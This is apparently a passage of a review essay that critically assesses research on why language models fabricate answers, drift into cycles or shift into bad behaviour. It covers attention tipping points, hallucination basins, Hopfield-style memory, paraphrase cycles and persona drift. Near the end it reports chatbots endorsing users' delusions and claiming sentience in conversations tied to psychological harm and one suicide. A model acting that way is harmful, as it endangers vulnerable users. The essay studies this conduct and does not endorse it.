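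The control makes this better evidence than the figure of 617, because ordinary growth in vector length should affect both kinds of text. The supplement also separates changes in length from changes in angle. But finding that a model distinguishes round-Earth from flat-Earth statements in its later layers doesn't show that it is about to write either one.

Earlier research had already found a direction in the residual stream that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In Pythia-12B, the good-to-bad direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with a refusal direction for the factual control, but between 0.38 and 0.65 for the three sensitive topics. The two physicists conclude that they have not rediscovered the refusal direction. Still, the overlap on the sensitive topics is large, since two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. On those topics, the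 order parameter may work partly because it uses a direction that researchers already knew.

#### Temperature runs

Johnson and Huo derive an approximate rule for how *x* changes from one output to the next when MLPs and normalisation are included. It resembles the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce steady states, cycles and chaos. Under this rule an answer can alternate between good and bad, whereas in the one-head model the change is permanent.

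To look for such patterns, the two physicists gave Pythia-12B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a flat-Earth prompt at temperatures up to 1.1. They grouped the sentences in each answer by shared character sequences, then classified the order of the groups as frozen, cyclic, intermittent, complex or noisy, among other patterns. The randomness of Llama's answers rose and fell as the temperature increased. They were intermittent at 0.1, complex at 0.2, frozen at 0.3 and 0.4, and noisy at 0.5. The next two answers were structured, and all those from 0.8 upwards were noisy.

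The return of frozen output at temperature 0.3 is consistent with a nonlinear map with noise. However, the result comes from one prompt with one label per temperature, so chance differences between sampled texts could produce the same irregular sequence. Repeating the test many times at each temperature would show whether chance explains the pattern. The method also groups sentences by spelling and doesn't separate good ones from bad ones, so it provides no information about $n^*$.

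#### Switching off attention between tokens

Huo and Johnson propose that the spread of attention controls how *x* moves. They measure this spread by the entropy of the attention weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across 360 prompts in GPT-2, entropy fell with depth, then stayed low until it rose again in the last layer. Larger versions of GPT-2 and a small Pythia model showed a similar fall.

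They then took one layer at a time, made every token in it attend only to itself, generated 60 tokens with greedy decoding and recorded the length of the first repeating cycle. Changing a low-entropy layer had the least effect on cycle lengths, while changing a high-entropy layer often made the model repeat a single token.

By intervening on the model, this experiment shows that the layers that mix many tokens do the most to keep GPT-2 out of the simplest loops. An ordinary explanation may be that many of the low-entropy heads use an attention sink, so changing them does little harm. The experiment also measures cycle length, so it is more informative about repetition than about good answers turning bad. A closer test would make the same change and check whether the first false sentence shifts in the direction the theory implies.

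### An independent test on GPT-2

Huo and Johnson cite an independent physics study, *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025), as building on their work. In it, Bhattacharjee and Lee test the original spin model with 20 short prompts they wrote, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is". For each prompt, they chose a correct next token, here "Berlin", and an incorrect one, "Rome".

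They then calculated which of the two tokens each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads should favour, and by how much, and compared this theoretical logit gap with the gap in the complete model's output. Head 5 in layer 3 matched best, with a correlation of about −0.70 across the 20 prompts, so its calculated preference accounts for about 48 per cent of the variation in the model's output gap.

The minus sign means that the more the complete model favoured the correct token, the more this head favoured the wrong one. Bhattacharjee and Lee interpret it as an antagonistic head, which encodes the right answer internally but writes the opposite preference to the residual stream. This is possible because heads in a model can push in opposite directions. But the spin model did not predict which head would be antagonistic, or that the strongest correlation would be negative.

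The correlation is less impressive because Bhattacharjee and Lee chose this head for having the strongest correlation out of 144. They report a probability below 0.001, which would be appropriate for a head chosen in advance. But if the heads were independent and unrelated to the output, at least one would show a correlation this strong about one time in ten. Measuring the same head on 20 new prompts would be an easy check.

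The calculation also gives every head the original token vectors as input. In the running model, earlier layers change these vectors before they reach head 5 in layer 3, so the theoretical gap describes what that head would do with an input it doesn't normally receive.

Bhattacharjee and Lee tested for a causal effect by switching off heads on one prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". GPT-2 wrongly gives "omnivores" a higher logit than "herbivores", with a gap of −0.85. Removing head 5 lowered the gap slightly, to −0.88, when it should have raised it if the head were pushing the output away from the correct answer. Removing a control head, which they picked for its low correlation with the output, lowered the gap to −1.72, a change 29 times as large.

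They conclude that a head's influence depends on the prompt and that the final choice emerges from many heads acting together. The data fit that conclusion well, but it is a problem for a theory that starts from a single head. They also say in the abstract that the ablations confirm a causal link, but the results from this one prompt don't support that claim. The experiment stops after one token, so it can't show whether a good answer later turns bad or whether $n^*$ correctly predicts when that happens.

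## Fabricated answers as basins of attraction

The $n^*$ formula is mainly about answers that start well and turn bad, but many fabricated answers are false from the first word. Several researchers explain these with basins of attraction. They propose that the model's internal state enters a region that leads to a false answer, and that the following layers or tokens keep it there. With a map of these regions, we could predict the outcome from the starting point alone, as with the ball in the two valleys. On some tasks, researchers can already tell true answers from false ones by the model's internal states. But those states could differ without a basin, and the main experiment that seems to show one has a simpler explanation.

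### Attention as a memory

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns as valleys in an energy landscape. Given a damaged pattern, the network moves downhill into a nearby valley and recovers the original. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a network of *N* neurons can hold about 0.15*N* random patterns. Near that limit, extra valleys appear that match no stored pattern, many of them mixtures of a few stored ones. Fabricated answers often resemble these mixtures, because they combine true details into something false.

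Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, showed that attention performs one step of a modern version of this network. Let the stored patterns be the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the current state be ξ. The energy is

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot \xi} + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi + \text{constant}$$

The first term is low when the state matches a stored pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. A downhill step of size one leads to

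$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\beta x_i\cdot\xi}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j\cdot\xi}}$$

This is the attention formula, with the query as the state, the keys as the stored patterns and β equal to $1/\sqrt{d}$. A transformer then multiplies the result by a value matrix. Only the query moves here, whereas all the tokens move in the clustering theory.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring the energy to a stationary value. A single update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern that differs clearly from the others, because the error shrinks exponentially with the pattern's separation. Separation is the pattern's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. The state settles near the average of a few patterns if they resemble one another but not the rest, and near the average of all the patterns if none stands out.

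For example, suppose two stored vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.9 and are far from all the others, and the state starts at the first. At β = 100, one update gives the first vector more than 99.99 per cent of the weight. At β = 10, it gives the first vector only 73 per cent, and further updates move the state towards an equal mixture of the two. The two vectors have separate valleys only when β is above 20.

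### Whether blending produces false answers

Mixed states, which blend several patterns, are normal in language models, so a mixed state alone can't be a sign of a false answer. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens each attention head in BERT needed to account for 90 per cent of its weight. Most heads averaged over several tokens, and heads in the first layers often averaged over more than half the text.

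Another gap is that the patterns stored in the attention formula are the tokens of the current text, whereas a fabricated biography or citation usually concerns facts that the model should have learned in training and stored in its weights. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) defines fabrication as a valley created by interference between stored facts, but only for a memory with an explicit energy function and a known list of facts. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports invented citations that merge the details of similar, highly cited papers. These citations look like blends, but the paper presents the link to Hopfield networks as a conceptual analogy.

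*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) comes closest to a demonstration. Its theory predicts that when a transformer's vectors have too few dimensions for the facts it must store, a lookup returns a mixture of stored answers. This should produce two kinds of error: a wrong fact about the right subject, such as a country's currency instead of its capital, or an answer that belongs to, or resembles, a close neighbour. In models with 24, 32 and 48 dimensions, 84 to 89 per cent of errors were of these kinds. At 48 dimensions, the model split its probability almost evenly between the correct answer and other facts about the same subject.

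This is a real test, because the errors could have been random. So blending seems to cause false answers in very small transformers, but the evidence for full-size language models is still only a resemblance.

Other experiments support the idea that transformers have an associative memory, but don't show that it blends facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that shallow transformers can use such a memory to store facts almost as efficiently as possible, and that a simplified model fabricates answers during one stage of training. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) replaced the keys and values that models computed from true prompts with ones computed from counterfactual prompts. Replacing both made every model give false answers to all the prompts, while replacing only the keys left 30 to 40 per cent of the answers correct. The models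 retrieved a planted falsehood intact rather than mixing two true facts.

The memory view has produced one useful prediction, about how fine-tuning damages existing knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues that new facts interfere most with old facts whose internal representations overlap with theirs. When the new facts concerned random identifiers, which overlap little with real names, the model's recall of old facts fell by at most 4 percentage points, even after it learned a million new ones. It forgot far more when the new facts concerned meaningful names. Engineers can measure the overlap before training, so they could use it to compare training sets. No one has used it to predict which individual questions a model will get wrong.

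### The theory of hallucination basins

In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) propose that a model has a basin in its internal states at each layer. They feed the model about 1,000 prompts that contain almost no information, such as "The" or "Hello", and average the internal states at each layer to get a reference state, $\mu^{\ell}$. The hallucination basin is a ball around this reference state. States inside the ball should stay there through later layers and produce the same output whatever the prompt was.

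A layer is radially contractive if it brings states closer to the reference state by at least a fixed factor α < 1:

$$\|h^{\ell+1}-\mu^{\ell+1}\| \le \alpha\,\|h^{\ell}-\mu^{\ell}\|$$

The trapping theorem concerns a block of layers that all do this inside a ball of radius *r*. If a state enters the ball, its distance from the reference state *k* layers later is at most $\alpha^k r$. With α = 0.9, twenty layers would reduce the distance to at most about 12 per cent of *r*. Any detail from the prompt would fade at the same rate.

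The theorem is correct, but it nearly repeats its own assumption, since layers that always pull a state inwards will obviously not let it out. The important question is whether real layers contract. Cherukuri and Varshney argue that they do when attention is close to uniform, and give the factor as

$$\alpha = L_N\,(1+L_A+L_F)$$

Here $L_A$ and $L_F$ limit how much attention and the MLP can stretch a difference between two states, and $L_N$ is the factor by which normalisation shrinks it. The bracket is never below 1. If $L_A$ and $L_F$ are both 0.5, normalisation has to more than halve every difference to bring α below 1. The proof assumes only that $L_N$ is below 1, then states that a suitable radius and level of attention entropy will also bring α below 1. That doesn't follow, because a smaller radius doesn't make normalisation shrink differences more.

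The proof also assumes post-norm layers, but the Llama models that Cherukuri and Varshney test are pre-norm. And contraction has to hold in every direction, whereas Farid found that trained layers in two small Pythia models stretch some differences about tenfold. Farid used ordinary prompts, so layers could still contract near the reference state, but someone would have to measure this.

Defining a basin as a region where the prompt makes no difference also fits fabricated answers poorly. An invented biography usually contains the name in the question and matches the profession the user mentioned, so it depends heavily on the prompt. The definition would better describe vague, generic text.

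### Detection by task

In the main experiments, Cherukuri and Varshney took answers labelled true or fabricated in datasets and averaged the internal states of each group. They then classified new answers by which average was closer. This method doesn't use the reference states. The table shows the best layer's AUROC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random fabricated answer as more suspicious than a random true one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

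| Task | Four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (MuSiQue) | 0.91–1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Factual questions (HaluEval QA) | 0.73–0.99 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.61–0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| True and false claims (FEVER) | 0.52–0.73 | not tested | not tested |
| Summaries (HaluEval) | 0.51–0.68 | not tested | not tested |

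In the small models, true and fabricated answers separate well on factual questions but overlap on summaries and misconceptions. Cherukuri and Varshney explain that when a question has one right answer, a model that fails to find it can only fall back to the reference state. Good summaries can take many forms, so both groups spread out. A common misconception is a confident but false memory, so it looks like a true one. They acknowledge that their theory fails when such memories exist.

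Results from the larger models contradict this explanation, because those models separate misconceptions almost perfectly and factual questions poorly. Each test used only 1,000 examples, but the reversal appears in both models.

In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector scored 1.00 on MuSiQue after a single layer, which is very early for a model to have worked out whether an answer that combines several facts is true. The prompt templates for MuSiQue and HaluEval include the answer, so the detector's perfect scores may come from differences in wording or length between true and false answers.

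A further theorem gives a lower bound on how widely true answers spread compared with fabricated ones:

$$\frac{\text{variance of true answers}}{\text{variance of fabricated answers}} \ge C\log(|A|+1)$$

where |*A*| is the number of valid answers. The bound rises with |*A*|, so summaries should have the highest ratio. The measured ratio was between 1.8 and 10 for factual questions and between 1.0 and 1.5 for summaries. The inequality can survive these data only if *C* is so small that it predicts nothing.

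For misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney describe several basins, one for each false belief, and prove that every state belongs to the basin with the nearest centre. States can be assigned to the nearest of any set of distinct points in this way, whether or not the points attract them.

#### Steering

Cherukuri and Varshney also pushed the internal states of true answers towards the average for fabricated ones. This raised the estimated probability of fabrication, which they call causal evidence of a basin. Pushing in the opposite direction, with a strength that depended on how close the state was to the basin, lowered the probability.

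However, the probability comes from their own classifier, which they trained on the same kind of internal states. Moving a state towards the average of one group makes a classifier more likely to assign it to that group. The same would happen with English and French sentences, so the shift isn't evidence of an attractor. The tests that changed the model while it was generating used five prompts and the same classifier to judge the results. To show that steering works, they would have to check whether the answers became true. To show a basin, they would have to push a state part of the way towards a group's average and check whether later layers carry it the rest of the way without help.

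### One prompt, two kinds of answer

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looks for basins in generated text. The experiment gives 61 prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. Some prompts ask for facts, some contain a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe"), and others mention things that don't exist, such as the "Krasnov Effect". Akarlar sampled 20 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7 and classified them by keyword search. For 27 prompts, at least two answers were correct and at least two were fabricated. For example, when asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model sometimes gave the correct answer, Naypyidaw, and sometimes Yangon.

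Comparing true and false answers to the same prompt is a good design because it removes differences between prompts. Akarlar found no difference between the two groups' next-token probabilities before the first token and a large one immediately after it. The difference passed the chosen threshold at that point in 23 of 25 prompts, and Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a true or false answer at the first token.

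The zero is guaranteed, because the same model reading the same prompt must produce the same probabilities. The jump is also expected, because the next tokens have to differ once one text contains the beginning of "Naypyidaw" and the other the beginning of "Yangon". Two correct answers that start with different words would diverge in the same way, so comparing pairs of correct answers would show how much of the jump is related to whether the answers are true.

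#### Corruption and correction

Akarlar then copied internal states between correct and fabricated answers to the same prompt. To corrupt a correct answer, Akarlar replaced its state at one layer, just after the first token, with the state from a fabricated answer, and let the model continue. To correct a fabricated answer, Akarlar replaced its state with the state from a correct one. Each test had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

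Corruption succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials and correction in 33.3 per cent, each at its best layer. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 and 16.0 per cent. Akarlar interprets this difference as a deep basin around fabricated answers, which is easy to enter and hard to leave.

But the model rarely answered these prompts correctly to begin with. When Akarlar sampled again without changing anything, only 10.4 per cent of the answers were correct. A large asymmetry would appear even without a basin if copying a state only disturbed the model and made it draw its answer afresh. Correction would then succeed about 10 per cent of the time and corruption up to 90 per cent, depending on how many answers were neither correct nor fabricated.

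The controls can't rule this out, because they cover only correction. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the 10.4 per cent of fresh answers that are correct, but the right comparison is with the share that are fabricated. In Akarlar's published counts, 32 per cent of answers across all 27 prompts are correct and 55 per cent are fabricated. Even the eight prompts with the fewest correct answers averaged 16 per cent correct, still above 10.4 per cent, so the patching experiment probably used prompts that the model usually gets wrong.

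The rates also varied between runs of the experiment. For the same layer and step, separate runs gave corruption rates of 87.5 and 58.3 per cent, and correction rates from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent. The headline figures are the highest of 28 layers, and Akarlar describes them as exploratory. Copying states over four steps instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent, which Akarlar takes as a sign of a deep basin. But it also raised the corruption rate from 58.3 to 75.0 per cent, as we would expect if a longer intervention simply has more effect.

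There is some evidence that a state from a correct answer carries useful information. Copying in a state from a correct answer to the same prompt corrected 33.3 per cent of fabricated answers, compared with 12.5 per cent when the state came from a correct answer to a different prompt, although a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. A test for a basin could use only prompts that the model gets right half the time, such as the one about the Amazon, for which Akarlar counted ten correct and ten fabricated answers. If corrupting a correct answer were still much easier than correcting a fabricated one, and much easier than corrupting it with a state from an unrelated fabricated answer, the base rate could not explain the difference.

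#### A forecast from the prompt

Akarlar's last experiment comes closer to a real forecast. A simple statistical model used the internal state at the end of each prompt, before any token was generated, to predict what share of the 20 answers would be fabricated. On prompts left out of its training, its predictions correlated with the observed shares at 0.776.

Most of this correlation comes from recognising the type of prompt. Among prompts about things that don't exist, the correlation was −0.05, and among those with a false premise it was −0.20. Among factual questions it was 0.45, but with only 14 prompts this could be chance. Predicting each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category, without using any internal states, does better, with a correlation of 0.84 on Akarlar's counts.

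Akarlar recognises this pattern and suggests that the prompt selects one of a few "regimes", each with its own basin. The data are consistent with that idea, but also with the simpler explanation that a model's internal state reflects the kind of question it was given. Sorting answers by key words also adds noise. None of the 20 answers about the 21st US president matched either list, so that prompt has a fabrication rate of zero even though the model never answered it correctly.

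### Predicting fabrication from internal features

*From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) also makes a forecast from the prompt, but does not assume basins. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept.

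Suresh and colleagues found that Pythia-160M activated more features when they shuffled the words of a text. In layer 9, the average number rose from 68 to 149. They call this "conceptual wandering" and suggest that a model imposes familiar concepts on unclear input.

They then asked Gemma 2B to summarise 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary for content that the article didn't support. A linear model using the features active while Gemma processed each article explained 27 per cent of the variation in these scores on articles not used to fit it. It also predicted whether a summary would score above the median with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

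Switching off ten of the 16,384 features lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. This is better evidence than a score from the same classifier used for steering, because the scoring model was applied to the finished text. But part of the drop could be regression to the mean, since almost any change to the worst summaries is likely to improve them. Switching off ten random features would show how large that part is.

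### Ordinary probes and semantic entropy

A theory of basins should predict something that simpler methods miss. One simpler method is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to separate true answers from false ones using the model's internal states. The detector in *Hallucination Basins* is itself such a probe. It needs the same labels and uses the same vectors, and its "distance to the basin" is the probe's score.

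Another simple method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested on language models in 2024. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If nine of ten answers name the same city, the entropy is 0.33, and if they are split evenly between two cities, it is 0.69. High entropy suggests the model is guessing. The method needs no labels or access to internal states, but it misses errors the model makes consistently.

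A basin theory cannot identify those consistent errors by itself, because a widely repeated misconception can be just as stable in a model as a fact, and nothing in the geometry shows which is false. Telling them apart requires labels, and with labels an ordinary probe can do the same job.

Neither Akarlar nor Cherukuri and Varshney compare their methods with semantic entropy. Suresh and colleagues compare theirs with other measures, including the similarity in wording between several sampled answers. On trivia questions (TriviaQA), their best layer had an AUROC of 0.71, and wording similarity had 0.69. On questions about a passage (CoQA), their best layer had 0.54, and wording similarity had 0.66. Their method has the advantage of using only the prompt.

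The dynamical account's one distinctive prediction is that a disturbed state should return to its basin. Akarlar mentions preliminary evidence for this. A probe could detect fabrication with about 80 per cent accuracy, but when Akarlar removed the direction the probe relied on, the signal came back within two or three steps and the model still fabricated. The signal may have returned because the state was in a basin, or because the false words were already in the text, where every later token can attend to them. Farid gives an explanation much like the second for why it is so hard to get GPT-2 out of repetition loops. Erasing the false words as well as the direction would distinguish between the two explanations.

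### Guessing as a result of training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fabrication begins as an ordinary classification error. If a model can't distinguish a false statement from a true one, it will sometimes produce the false one. They argue that fabrication then persists because most tests reward guessing. Their explanation doesn't refer to attention.

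Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs *k* points, guessing pays only when the probability of being right is above

$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

The threshold is 50 per cent with a penalty of one point and 75 per cent with a penalty of three. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the leading benchmarks are scored instead of adding new tests for fabrication.

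Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this account. They argue that a transformer continues patterns in text and has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. In their view, it produces plausible text where training data are sparse, and no reward can change that. Their evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each answer against a database and blocks any it can't confirm. It let no false answers through on questions about US rivers and about philosophers.

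This shows only that checking answers against a reliable database works. A filter that passes only confirmed answers would give the same result whether fabrication came from incentives, architecture or anything else. Their claim about uncertainty also conflicts with other evidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that larger models estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. Even if declining is just another pattern of words, as Ackermann and Emanuilov say, training can teach a model to decline when its confidence is low.

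They are right that better incentives can't supply missing knowledge. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates facts that a model never learned from facts that it stored too coarsely. If each question has 1,024 possible answers and the facts have no structure, a model needs 10 bits of memory per fact to recall them all. With less memory, it must make some errors if it always answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two views: limits of this kind set a minimum rate of fabrication, and incentives raise the rate above that minimum. This seems the most plausible position, because a model can lack a fact for many reasons, but what it does when it lacks one depends on training.

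### Why leading models differ so much

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures what models do when they lack a fact. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. The rest are mostly refusals to guess. In October and November 2026 the firm reported rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

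A theory of attention alone can explain very little of this spread. One model guesses about fifteen times as often as another, but the softmax, the energy function and the possibility of mixed states are common to transformers in general. The differences must come from the weights, and therefore from training, or from the settings and software around the model. For a basin theory to be useful here, someone would have to calculate from each model's weights how many questions fall into a fabrication basin and how many lead to "I don't know", which no one has done for any of these models.

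The spread is a problem for the claim that fabrication is an architectural necessity, at least as an explanation of how often it happens. It fits the incentive account better but doesn't prove it, because the four models also differ in their data, their size and the questions they fail. A better test would be to train several copies of one base model with different penalties for wrong answers and measure how often each copy guesses. If only the penalties mattered, the rates would follow the thresholds above. Researchers could also measure how strongly each copy's layers contract towards its reference state. If this predicted the rates better than the penalties did, it would be the first good reason to think that fabrication depends on basins.

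## Drift and cycles in long conversations and repeated rewriting

If a model's behaviour has attractors, they should be easiest to see when its output is repeatedly fed back as input, because each round gives the system another chance to settle. Researchers have had models repeatedly rewrite their own text, had two copies of a model talk to each other, and studied long conversations between models and people, some of which ended in serious harm. The evidence for an attractor is good for repeated rewriting. In studies of conversations, "attractor" has mostly meant a state that many runs end up in, without a test of whether a conversation returns to that state after being disturbed.

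### Paraphrases that alternate between two wordings

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The models included GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and the texts were in English and Chinese. The models tended to alternate between two wordings rather than producing new ones. In one example about the US Senate, the filibuster is a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

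To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each text $T_i$ with the one two rounds earlier:

$$\tau = 1 - \text{average of } d(T_i, T_{i-2})$$

Here *d* is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On English sentences, τ was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, which had a weaker cycle. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, but comparisons between all pairs of rounds rule this out, because texts from even-numbered rounds resembled each other more than they resembled those from odd-numbered rounds, and vice versa.

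The word "attractor" fits repeated paraphrasing better than ordinary generation. The model's only input at each step is the latest paraphrase, so the system can return to an earlier state, which it can't do when the text keeps growing.

A model that always gives the same paraphrase of the same text, and has a finite number of paraphrases to choose from, must eventually enter a cycle. But the observed cycle is surprisingly short. If each of a million paraphrases led to a randomly chosen successor, the model would take about 600 rounds on average to enter a cycle, and the cycle itself would average about 600 rounds.

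A simple rule would explain a two-step cycle. If a model always produces its highest-ranked wording that differs from the text it is given, it will alternate between its top two wordings. If it must also avoid the text before that, it needs a third wording, and the cycle should have three steps. Wang and colleagues found a three-step cycle when they gave the model both earlier texts, and they explain it in much the same way. The rule also predicts a four-step cycle for a model that must avoid its last three texts, which would be easy to test.

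#### Attempts to break the cycle

The cycle persisted through most disturbances, including when Wang and colleagues chose one of four prompts at random in each round and when four different models took turns. Higher temperatures made the texts vary more, but the alternation continued until the output became nonsense. A prompt for more varied grammar and syntax lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67.

These tests understate the effect of randomness, because the standard procedure generated ten candidates per round and used the most probable one as the next round's input. Using a random candidate instead weakened the cycle.

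Wang and colleagues also edited 5 per cent of the text after every round, which comes close to testing whether the system recovers from a disturbance. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the models seem to have undone most of the changes. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. A cleaner test would disturb the text once and check whether the model returns to the same two wordings or settles on a new pair.

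After finding the cycle, Wang and colleagues proposed that it arises in any reversible task, meaning one whose output can be used to get back to the original. They then tried four more such tasks, and τ ranged from 0.65 for changes of style to 0.87 for translation into another language and back. The translation result is weak evidence, because the instructions make the text alternate between two languages. Because all four tasks were reversible, the test can't show that irreversible tasks, such as summarising, behave differently.

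### Two copies of a model in conversation

In its May 2025 system card, a report on tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described an unexpected pattern that it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. When two copies of Claude talked freely, the conversation drifted towards profuse gratitude and abstract spiritual language. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) says that more than 90 per cent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual thanks and then to exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary.

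Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had models from six laboratories talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, and several models, not only Claude, reached the bliss state. They then tested the models on hazardous requests, such as questions about dangerous chemicals. Models gave more safe responses after a dialogue than before it, and the most aligned responses came after dialogues that had reached the bliss state. Finding an attractor therefore doesn't tell us whether the behaviour there is harmful.

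One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner, so a small bias grows with every turn. Not every tendency grows this way. Ko and Geiping found that when two copies of a model discussed a controversial topic without assigned sides, their support for it settled at a level characteristic of that model rather than becoming more extreme.

#### Whether anyone has measured an attractor

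Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, both between copies of the same model and between different models. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers and compared where the debates ended. Debates between copies started in a shared region, then moved apart towards regions typical of each model. The debates ended in similar regions when they repeated some with three random seeds, and when they removed the assigned sides.

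To show that the regions are distinct, they divided the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They interpret any score above 1 as separation. But the score can be rewritten as

$$S = \frac{W_A + W_B + \|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2}{W_A}$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of the two groups and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their centres. This is always above 1, and two groups with the same centre and equal spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2, so the plotted paths are better evidence of separation than the score.

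The measure of how far each model moved towards its partner has a related problem. It measures movement from the model's usual endpoint, along a line that starts at that same endpoint. A random offset in the endpoint therefore affects both the movement and the line, and makes the model appear to move towards its partner. As a result, models whose debates vary most from run to run will look the most easily influenced. A simpler comparison avoids this bias and shows that partners do become more alike. The final responses of two different models were 23.6 per cent closer, on average, when the models had debated each other than when each had debated its own copy.

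Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like" and say they use the term by analogy. They show that the endpoints are reproducible, which an attractor requires, but not that a conversation returns to its usual region after a disturbance. One way to test this would be to pair a model with a different partner for ten turns, replace the partner with a copy of the model, and see whether the conversation goes back there. Ko and Geiping also cite Bricknell (2026), who found several clusters of end states in DeepSeek-V3 and could predict them from the input conversation. This is closer to a map of basins because it connects the starting point to the outcome.

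### Drift away from the assistant character

Developers train chatbots to behave like helpful assistants, but this character can fade during a long conversation. Ko and Geiping cite two studies of this drift. Li and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in models' internal states, the "Assistant Axis", along which the models drift in long conversations. The drift is strongest when the conversation turns to the model's own nature or the user is emotionally vulnerable.

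A model can drift from its usual character without converging on any other behaviour, so drift alone is not evidence of an attractor. Farid conjectures that coherent behaviour before drift is a metastable state. If so, a model should keep its character for an unpredictable time and then lose it abruptly, with roughly the same chance of losing it on every turn. If the model instead attends less and less to its original instructions as the text grows, its character should fade gradually and at a similar pace in every conversation.

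Averaging over many conversations can't distinguish these two accounts, because abrupt changes at different times average out to a smooth decline. Tracking individual conversations along the Assistant Axis could show which account is right.

### A claimed forecast of delusional conversations

The most ambitious claim about long conversations concerns people who developed delusions while using chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. Some believed the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery, and one died by suicide. A language model labelled each message for 28 kinds of content, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming the chatbot is sentient.

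The physicists Johnson and Huo say in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) that they predicted patterns in these logs eleven months before the logs appeared. They analysed 207,443 chatbot turns from 3,278 of the conversations, using the Stanford labels to separate good turns from bad. The table shows how three properties of a conversation changed the odds that the chatbot's next turn would be bad.

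| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was bad | 4.73 | 3.48–6.42 |
| User's previous turn was bad | 2.70 | 1.75–4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

Johnson and Huo argue that only their theory predicts this order. They say that length would matter if chatbots simply got worse in long conversations, and that the first two odds ratios would be about equal if topics simply persisted. They also correctly predicted that bad turns would cluster.

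#### What the time-stamped paper predicted

The dated prediction comes from the April 2025 paper, in which Johnson and Huo derived the tipping point $n^*$ for a single attention head writing a single answer. That paper does not discuss multi-turn conversations and leaves deeper transformers to future work. The 2026 paper covers these conversations by recalculating $n^*$ after each turn.

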